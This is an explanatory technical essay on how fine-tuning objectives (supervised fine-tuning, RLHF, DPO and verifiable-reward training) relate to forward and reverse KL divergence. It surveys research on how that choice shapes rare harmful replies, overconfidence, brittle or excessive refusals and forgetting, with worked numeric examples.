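# Hedging and committing: how the fine-tuning objective shapes a language model's safety failures

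## Two kinds of fine-tuning objective and the claim about their failures

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus. Developers use it to make a model answer requests instead of merely continuing a document, and decline requests that could lead to harm. There are two broad methods. One is to train the model to imitate example replies. The other is to score replies, usually the model's own, and train the model towards whatever scores well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by the source of the training text, which experts supply in the first method and the model generates in the second.

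Many researchers hold that the choice between training on examples and training on scores shapes how the finished model fails. They argue that imitating examples makes a model hedge by spreading probability over everything in them, so rare harmful replies keep their share. Training on scores, they argue, makes a model commit by concentrating probability on a few replies, which leaves it confidently wrong on some questions and refusing by rote on others. This view rests on the fact that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, depends on which distribution comes first.

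### A model as a distribution over replies

A language model has no single reply to a prompt. It has a probability for every possible reply, and it builds these up from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

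$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The softmax never returns exactly zero, so every possible reply, including a harmful one, has some probability unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. The small probability of a harmful reply to a particular request is called the request's tail probability. If it is one in ten thousand, a tester who tries the request twenty times will almost certainly see no harmful reply, but if a million users each send it once, about a hundred will get one.

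Probability is also different from truth. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes that high probability in the distribution that training tries to approximate "means typical, not correct".

### What the four methods optimise

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a dataset $D$ of prompts with good replies and raises the probability of those replies. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as

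$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The logarithm makes neglect expensive. An example reply to which the model gives probability 0.5 contributes −0.7 to the sum, and one at 0.001 contributes −6.9. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, identify SFT with behaviour cloning, the older technique of copying an expert's recorded actions.

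Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices with a score $r(x,y)$. The language model then generates replies of its own, and training maximises an objective that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

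$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own replies. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the optimiser tends to find replies that score highly under the reward model but that people don't like.

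Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons and dispenses with both the reward model and the sampling. Write $g(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the amount by which training has raised a reply's log-probability above its level in the reference model. For a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, DPO minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

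where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains on the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. The formula comes out of the RLHF objective. One solves that objective for the best possible model, turns the solution round so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model's probabilities, and puts this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that a person prefers one item to another. An awkward normalising constant appears on the way and cancels, because it is the same for both replies.

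Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) puts a program in the place of the reward model. The program returns $R(x,y) = 1$ for a correct reply and 0 otherwise, and training maximises

$$\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Lambert's examples are an arithmetic problem, where a program checks whether the final answer is 77, and a Python function that has to pass unit tests. Some teams also keep a KL penalty here, though its weight can be small. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 0.01 in training small open models on mathematics.

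### Two directions of one divergence

Let $p$ be a target distribution and $q$ the model's. The forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

and the reverse KL divergence swaps the roles:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Each is zero when the two distributions are identical, and only then.

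The forward sum weights each reply by how often the target produces it. A reply that is common in the target but nearly absent from the model adds a lot to the sum, while one that the target hardly ever produces adds very little, however often the model produces it. The reverse sum weights each reply by how often the model produces it, so it is large when the model often produces replies that the target rarely does. A reply that the model never produces adds nothing to the reverse sum, even if it makes up half of the target.

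SFT minimises the forward divergence, and the proof takes one line. Let $\hat p$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/N$ on each of $N$ training examples, and leave the prompts out of the notation. Aboulalaâ expands the divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second is the negative of the SFT sum, divided by $N$. So the parameters that maximise the likelihood of the examples also minimise forward KL to the data. Sun and van der Schaar show that matching whole replies gives the same training objective as matching one token at a time.

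For RLHF, Lambert's derivation goes through an intermediate distribution, the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the reverse divergence gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_\star) = -J(\theta)/\beta + \log Z$, averaged over prompts. Since $Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, maximising the RLHF objective is the same as minimising reverse KL to $\pi_\star$. The penalty inside $J$ is also a reverse KL, but it measures distance from the reference model rather than from the reweighted model $\pi_\star$, and writers on the subject do not always say which of the two they mean.

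The direction of KL that a method uses depends partly on the information available to it. Demonstrations supply samples from the target but no way to compute the target's probability for a new reply. Sun and van der Schaar identify this as the obstacle to imitation by reverse KL, and they get around it by training another network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own output. A reward makes it possible to compute any reply's probability under $\pi_\star$, up to a normalizing constant, but sampling from such a target is intractable, which is why *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes forward KL as infeasible in that setting.

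SFT and RLHF also differ in their targets. The target of SFT is the data, while the target of RLHF is $\pi_\star$, which gives low-reward replies less probability than the reference model does, regardless of the direction of the divergence. For example, if the reference model gives a harmful reply probability 0.01, the reward is 0 for that reply and 1 for all others, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the harmful reply has a probability of about 0.0014 under $\pi_\star$.

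### An example with three replies

In this example, a prompt has three possible replies, two good and one harmful. The target distribution, which could be a set of examples with a little bad material left in it, gives them probabilities (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Training can produce only two models, a spread-out one with probabilities (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) and a concentrated one with probabilities (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). The table shows how much each reply contributes to each divergence, in nats.

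| Divergence and model | Good reply A | Good reply B | Harmful reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, spread-out model | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| Forward KL, concentrated model | −0.34 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Reverse KL, spread-out model | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Reverse KL, concentrated model | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Forward KL favors the spread-out model, even though that model gives the harmful reply forty times its share in the target. The harmful reply's own term in the divergence is slightly negative. The model's only penalty comes from the probability missing from the two good replies, and it is small compared with the 1.73 nats that almost dropping reply B adds for the concentrated model. Reverse KL favors the concentrated model because the harmful reply adds 1.48 nats for the spread-out model, while losing reply B adds nothing for the concentrated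 one.

Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the target distribution. The contrast depends on the model having a limited set of distributions to choose from. A model flexible enough to copy the target exactly would have zero divergence in both directions, so the contrast may not appear.

### The claim in four premises

A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. Abstention is saying "I don't know" instead of answering. A refusal is declining to help with a harmful request. Over-refusal is declining to help with a harmless one, as when an early chat model in Lambert's book wouldn't explain how to kill a Linux process,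 that is, stop a program.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two refusal requirements as probabilities. For each harmful request, the model should give a safe reply with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, and for each harmless request, a safe and helpful one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A model that refuses everything meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second.

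With these terms the common view becomes an argument with four premises.

1. SFT covers mass, while preference training and reward training seek modes.

2. Covering keeps rare harmful replies alive. Training text contains some bad material, and a model under pressure to give weight to everything in it gives weight to that as well.

3. Seeking modes produces confident wrong answers. When training piles probability onto one answer, the model gives that answer with near-certainty whether or not it is right, and the spread of alternatives that would have signalled doubt is gone.

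4. Seeking modes produces brittle refusals. The model settles on one way of refusing, tied to a narrow set of cues. A harmful request in unusual wording misses the cues, and a harmless request that happens to contain them sets off a refusal.

The argument depends on the first premise. Dirty data could cause a model to keep producing harmful replies under any objective, and a carelessly designed reward could teach overconfidence, so premises 2 to 4 might each be true of real models even if the divergence has little to do with it. If the view is right, though, a developer who switches from one kind of objective to the other exchanges one safety failure for another.

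### Who has drawn the contrast

*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) describes an earlier version of this contrast, for generative models in general. According to the paper, when a model lacks the capacity to fit every mode, forward KL produces a broad model that "hedges between modes", while reverse KL produces a narrow one around a few of them. The paper favors forward KL because maximum likelihood does not let a model drop part of the data.

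Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the language of commitment in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They sorted training methods by three features: whether the model trains on replies it has just generated, whether it takes more than one training step on each of those replies, and whether training pushes down the probability of bad replies. In toy problems and with full-scale language models, methods that train on fresh replies or push down bad ones generally beat methods that only raise the likelihood of good replies in a fixed dataset. They argue that the better methods win because they are mode-seeking and can "commit to a certain subset of high-reward responses". The advantage of committing here is largely speed, since Tajwar and colleagues note that all the methods aim at the same optimal model when given full data coverage and unlimited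 computation.

Other papers treat this narrowing as a drawback. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that maximising reward without a KL penalty drives a model towards its single best reply even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so the collapse is a separate problem from a faulty reward. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes all current RLVR methods as minimising reverse KL and therefore prone to settling on one solution.

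Both kinds of objective have been linked to hallucination. Premise 3 ties confident errors to mode-seeking, but Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that covering can cause hallucination. In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher. Forward KL requires the student to cover everything the teacher might write, and a student too small to do this can put probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. When they moved in steps from forward to reverse KL on a news summarisation task, the summaries became less diverse and often better. Aboulalaâ likewise links the KL direction used in maximum likelihood to a model's tendency to hallucinate.

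By 2026, papers were stating the first premise in passing. Jha and colleagues open their abstract by describing SFT as "a mode-covering forward-KL objective" and reinforcement learning as a mode-seeking reverse-KL one. Lambert derives the pairing and uses it to explain why reinforcement learning erases less of a model's existing knowledge, which is roughly the opposite of what the words "covering" and "seeking" suggest.

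Safety researchers have deliberately chosen a direction of the KL divergence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that mode-seeking suits a developer who wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations and discard others. In *PolicyAlign*, the teacher is a model with a written safety policy in its context. The student, which does not see the policy, generates replies and learns to match the teacher's probabilities on them. Wu and colleagues chose reverse KL because they wanted to keep probability off replies that break the policy, and did not need the student to reproduce every reply the teacher might give. *SafeSteer* (2026) also uses reverse KL, to drive the model towards "a single, explicit refusal mode", which is close to what premise 4 describes as the source of brittleness. A question-and-answer chapter in *The Hitchhiker's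 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the usual advice that reverse KL is "good for safety" and forward KL is good for diversity, though the divergence in question there is the penalty against the reference model.

Mass-covering objectives are also useful in safety work. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a separate model to generate bad replies so that the main model can learn to avoid them. It trains this generator with a mass-covering divergence to find as many different kinds of bad reply as possible.

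*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) assigns the safety benefits the other way round, reporting that forward KL suppresses harmful replies more aggressively and reverse KL better preserves helpful ones. In its tests on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, forward KL gave the lowest harmfulness and the largest rise in over-refusal. An equal mixture of the two gave the highest harmfulness and the smallest rise in over-refusal, and reverse KL fell in between. The target probably explains the reversal. The student learns from a teacher that has extra guidance in its context and mostly refuses harmful requests, so when forward KL trains the student to cover the teacher's replies, it trains the student to cover those refusals.

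## When the terms mass-covering and mode-seeking apply to language models

Premise 1 pairs SFT with mass-covering, and preference and reward training with mode-seeking. That contrast appeared in the three-reply example because training could produce only two models, but training a real language model can produce far more. A divergence can also enter fine-tuning in three places, and reversing it has a different effect in each, whereas the pairing assumes that each method contains one divergence in a fixed direction.

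### Fit, penalty and teacher

In SFT the divergence measures the fit to the data. It is forward KL by convention, and a developer can choose another without giving up imitation. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) does the algebra for the α-divergences, a family that runs between the two directions of KL as a number α changes. The loss for a token to which the model gives probability $q$ becomes

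$$-\,\bar q^{\,1-\alpha} \log q$$

where the bar means that the optimiser treats the factor as a constant. The derivation counts the token in the example as the only correct one at its position. At α = 1 the factor is 1 and the loss is that of ordinary SFT. At α = 0.5 it is the square root of $q$, so a token at probability 0.81 keeps nine-tenths of its weight in training and a token at 0.0001 keeps a hundredth. A model trained this way learns only from examples, yet examples that it would hardly ever have produced itself have little effect on it.

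In RLHF, the divergence is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That penalty helps define the best possible model, so reversing the direction of the divergence also changes which model is best.

In distillation, the divergence measures how closely a student matches its teacher. The teacher's distribution is the target in either direction, so comparing the two directions here comes closest to the textbook contrast between mass-covering and mode-seeking. The direction ought to matter when a student cannot copy its teacher exactly, and the students in the summarisation test by Agarwal and colleagues were smaller than their teachers.

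### The target of reward training

RLHF minimises reverse KL to $\pi_\star$, the reference model reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, because the reward and the penalty are both averages over the model's own replies and combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi(y) - \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\star) + \beta \log Z$$

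The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\star$, so this reward-tilted distribution is the unique optimum for both RLHF and DPO.

In the ratio of two replies' probabilities $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\star(y_1)}{\pi_\star(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to determine when the target itself has more than one likely answer.

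Suppose the reference model gives two replies the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the higher-reward reply is $e^{100}$ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other under $\pi_\star$. The factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.01 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. Even if the replies are equally good and the reward gap is an accident of the reward model's training, $\pi_\star$ at β = 0.001 gives one of them almost all of their combined probability.

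When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the two replies keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever β is. This is usual in RLVR, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one correct answer started out 15 times as likely as another, and the ratio was the same at the end. Lowering β removes wrong answers from the target, but a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives stays just as rare relative to other correct answers.

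Two replies that differ in both reward and reference probability tie at one value of β. In another simulation, one reply had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one had reward 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. They should tie where β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained model did prefer the common reply at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

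Reward training can also minimise the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star \| \pi_\theta)$, which amounts to SFT on replies drawn from $\pi_\star$. Several methods approximate such draws by sampling many replies and keeping those with high reward, then fine-tune on the replies they keep. These methods train on scores but minimise a forward KL, so they do not fit on either side of premise 1.

### A model that can match its target

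GX-Chen and colleagues fitted two kinds of model to a target with more than one peak. The first was a single bell curve, with only a centre and a width to adjust. As textbooks describe, reverse KL put the curve on one peak and forward KL stretched it across the target. The second model had a separate adjustable probability for every outcome, and it came close to the target under either divergence.

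The same happens in the three-reply example once the model can assign any probabilities to the three replies. Both divergences fall to zero at (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), where the harmful reply has a 1% probability. It got 40% under forward KL and 0.5% under reverse KL because training could choose between only two models. To get below 1%, the developer has to change the target, by cleaning the examples or by giving the harmful reply a lower reward.

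Changing the target can also produce commitment without reverse KL. Suppose the reference model has those three probabilities, the rewards are 1.0 for reply A, 0.9 for reply B and 0 for the harmful reply, and β is 0.01. Under $\pi_\star$, reply A is then about 22,000 times as likely as reply B, and reply B's share drops from 49.5% to about 0.005%. A flexible model that learned this target would commit to reply A just as completely with forward KL, the covering divergence, as with reverse KL.

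In practice, training can make a model settle on one answer even when another earns the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of β from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all runs but one, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had already preferred before training.

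The ratio formula explains only part of this. When the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that ends with only 2s has therefore missed the optimum. A run that ends with only 1s has missed it too, unless the original model almost never answered 2. Something during training must have moved these runs past the optimum.

The researchers then changed the target but kept the training algorithm almost the same. They increased each good reply's reward by β times the amount by which its log-probability under the reference model fell below that of the most likely good reply. In the ratio formula, this bonus exactly cancels the differences in the reference model's probabilities for good replies, so all good replies are equally likely under the new target. In many runs, the model then learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often, and diversity increased with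 either direction of the KL penalty.

The evidence is weaker for open-ended chat. Qwen3-1.7B produced 3.96 distinct kinds of reply per prompt after training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each reply against the average of a group of replies to the same prompt. With the adjusted reward, it produced 4.14 under a reverse-KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning did not rise with the adjusted reward.

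The ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of the penalty more carefully. The type of penalty helps shape the target distribution and also determines which divergence training implicitly minimises. When the penalty is weak, or all correct answers earn equal rewards, forward and reverse KL penalties both tend to specify a target concentrated on one high-reward region.

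### Changing the direction of the penalty

A developer who wants more varied replies might replace $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$. The best possible model is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the largest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that following the gradient of this objective is not the same as minimising forward KL to any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. The reward term still averages over the model's own replies, as it does in any reinforcement learning, and only the penalty has turned round.

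The two formulas differ most for replies with low reward. In the earlier example, the harmful reply has reference probability 0.01 and reward 0, and every other reply has reward 1. At β = 0.5, its target probability is 0.33% under the forward-KL penalty and 0.14% under the reverse-KL penalty. At β = 0.01, it is about one in ten thousand under the forward-KL penalty and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, effectively zero, under the reverse-KL penalty. The direction of the penalty can therefore matter a lot for rare replies, even for a model that matches its target perfectly. Both results depend on the reward model giving the harmful reply a lower reward. If it gives every reply the same reward, the harmful reply's target probability stays at 0.01 under either penalty.

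The earliest systematic comparison of penalties is f-DPO, from *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$, with $f(1) = 0$, to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and averages the result over the reference model's replies. Choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives the reverse-KL penalty, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives the forward-KL penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions more evenly, and the α-divergences give penalties in between.

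The normalising constant that cancels in DPO stays in place for most other penalties if one follows the same derivation. Wang and colleagues showed that it does drop out whenever the derivative $f'$ is undefined at zero, which covers all the penalties just named. The reward is then $\beta f'(u)$ plus a number that is the same for every reply, and the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(u_c) - \beta f'(u_r)\big)\Big]$$

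with $u_c$ for the chosen reply and $u_r$ for the rejected one. For reverse KL, $f'(u) = \log u + 1$, and this is ordinary DPO. For forward KL, $f'(u) = -1/u$, which never rises above zero however likely the chosen reply becomes. Raising the chosen reply can therefore widen the margin between the two by at most β, and any further gain has to come from pushing the rejected reply down.

Their first test used GPT-2-large and film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. At the same divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though PPO trained on the classifier's true scores. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, was lowest with reverse KL and highest with forward KL.

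In the main test, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They changed only the penalty between runs. For each test prompt, they drew 25 replies. Self-BLEU measures how much those replies overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

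| Penalty | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the pattern as the familiar trade-off in which mode-seeking reverse KL aligns the model well and mass-covering forward KL keeps its outputs diverse. The order does fit premise 1. But a forward-KL penalty has a different optimum, and the same β does not keep a model equally close to the reference model under both penalties. If accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the chosen reply higher, as is usual with DPO, then 54.30% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.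 A model that has learned little from the preferences would keep most of the reference model's variety for that reason alone. The experiment rules out the data as the cause of the difference, but it cannot separate the effect of the KL direction from the effect of how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

f-DPO also has a calibration result, which bears on premise 3. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Wang and colleagues proved that two models that are close to each other cannot differ much in ECE:

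$$\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_1) - \mathrm{ECE}(\theta_2) \le \mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_1} \| \pi_{\theta_2})}\Big]$$

So a model that stays near a well-calibrated reference model is also well calibrated. This guarantee covers only very small changes, because ECE cannot exceed 1 and the upper bound reaches 1 at a divergence of 1/8 nat.

For the accompanying experiment, Wang and colleagues used the same model and dataset and treated each pair of replies as a two-way prediction of which one a person preferred, not which one was true. They calculated the model's confidence from its length-normalised scores for the chosen and rejected replies. They trained with reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL and three α-divergences, each at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose during training, but less with larger β. They found that calibration on this task worsens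 as a model moves further from where it started, but they draw no conclusion about which direction of KL calibrates better.

### Models that cannot match their target

Researchers disagree about whether language models are flexible enough to avoid the textbook contrast. GX-Chen and colleagues count large models as flexible. Dymetman (2026) argues in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that they usually are not, at least for RLVR's targets. A network that generates one token at a time has to set the probabilities of early tokens so that complete replies are correct and occur in the right proportions. Theorists have shown that, for some simple checking programs, no such network can match the filtered distribution exactly.

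With rewards of 0 and 1 and no penalty, the objective has no single best model. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives all the correct answers in varied proportions. Adding a KL penalty makes the best model unique. As β shrinks towards zero, $\pi_\star$ approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the right ones kept. The earlier warning about small β doesn't apply here because it concerned graded rewards, where a small difference in reward makes one answer dominate.

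The effect of a given β also depends on the base model. For 90% of replies to be correct under the target, β must be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, no reward is needed.

Problems arise when the model cannot represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. Each reply consists of three tokens, each with three possible values, so there are 27 possible replies. The checker accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match, and about 35% of the base model's replies pass. The model being trained chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot use the first token, which the last must match.

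Training this model with a reverse-KL objective at β = 0.2 put 97% of its probability on the three replies that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, a single reply had 97%, although the filtered model spreads about 49% over the six valid replies that do not repeat one token. Reverse KL thus made the model accurate but removed nearly all of its variety. Within the same limits, forward KL to the filtered model kept the variety and stayed much closer to the filtered model, but only about 39% of its replies were correct. Premise 1 holds in full in this case.

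In a further run, Dymetman gave the model full memory, so that it could represent the filtered distribution exactly, but even then it collapsed at small β. Early in training, concentrating probability on a few correct replies gave the fastest improvement, and the probability never spread out again. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β largely prevented the collapse. A similar effect could explain why the runs with 1 and 2 overshot their optimum.

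Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test on full-sized models in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. They took the filtered model as the explicit target and used α-divergences to train toward it. Their scale runs the opposite way from the one in f-DPO, with forward KL at α = 0 and reverse KL at α = 1. They drew 256 attempts at each of 200 held-out problems, and counted a problem as easy if at least 80% of attempts succeeded and as unsolved if none did.

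| Training method | Became easy | Solved before, unsolved after | Unsolved before, solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α = 0.25 (nearer forward KL) | 26 | 3 | 7 |

The two α rows share a target and an algorithm, so the change from 3 lost problems to 16 is about the cleanest measurement of direction's effect in the literature. The two GRPO rows differ only in the strength of the penalty, and the losses go from 3 to 24. So direction affects this model, and adding or removing a penalty has at least as large an effect. Comparisons of a covering method with plain GRPO, which has no penalty, mix the two effects.

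Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the filtered target is sound and that diversity is lost because of the divergence used to approximate it within a limited family of models. This is compatible with the findings on graded rewards, where the target itself is narrow. They leave open whether the divergence changes where the best reachable model lies or only the route that training takes, and they propose raising α gradually during training to find out. Their evidence comes from one base model and one task, and training with low values of α needed a cap on the training signal to stay stable. They also caution anyone applying the method to safety training that models trained with the mass-covering settings follow the checker less strictly, which does little harm in mathematics but could do more where the checker enforces a policy.

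*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes a forward-KL method to restore lost diversity, but its derivation suggests that something other than reverse KL causes the loss. It models GRPO as reward training with no entropy bonus. Without that bonus, the target shrinks to the single highest-scoring reply, which forward KL would reproduce just as faithfully. The method gives each group of sampled replies a new target that spreads probability according to reward, and it fits that target with a squared error instead of forward KL. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference standard. Because the target, the loss and the KL direction all changed together, this result does not show that the change in direction caused the gain.

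### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In experiments, reinforcement learning preserved a model's existing abilities better than SFT did, although the terms mode-seeking and mass-covering suggest the opposite. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles) and measured how far accuracy fell on other tests. These included two safety datasets, because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the trained task with no noticeable loss elsewhere. SFT caused much larger losses, whether it used correct answers from a larger model or correct answers the model itself had written before training. Lowering SFT's learning rate reduced these losses but also reduced the gain on the trained task.

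To explain this, they simulated a target with an old peak for existing knowledge and a new peak for the task. When the model was a single bell curve, the usual expectation held. By the time it had learned 90% of the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two peaks of its own, which is closer to a language model with many abilities, the overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12 under forward KL and barely changed under reverse KL. Reverse KL could move one of the model's peaks to the new task, while forward KL took probability from the old peak to cover the new data.

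Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of this result, and their proof makes the role of the target easy to see. Let $w$ be the share of probability that a model keeps on its old behaviour, and suppose that old and new replies do not overlap. If the examples show only new behaviour, the forward divergence is

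$$\log \frac{1}{1-w} + \text{a term that does not depend on } w$$

This grows with $w$, so the best value of $w$ is zero, even for a model that already reproduces the old behaviour perfectly. If old examples make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the best value is $w = \lambda$.

The reverse-KL objective in their comparison keeps the old behaviour, but forward KL would also keep it if given the same target, because that target already contains the old behaviour. The difference in targets still fairly reflects practice. The target of RLHF is a reweighted copy of the reference model and inherits everything the reference model does, whereas an SFT dataset contains only what someone put into it. SFT covers that data, which may not represent the model's earlier abilities. If the dataset has no refusals, nothing in the SFT objective preserves them.

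The KL penalty is a minor part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, and the balance between learning and forgetting was similar except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on replies the model has just written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found in experiments on language models and robots that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the trained and the original model, measured on the new task. Among the many models that solve a task, reinforcement learning on fresh replies tended to find one close to the original, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away.

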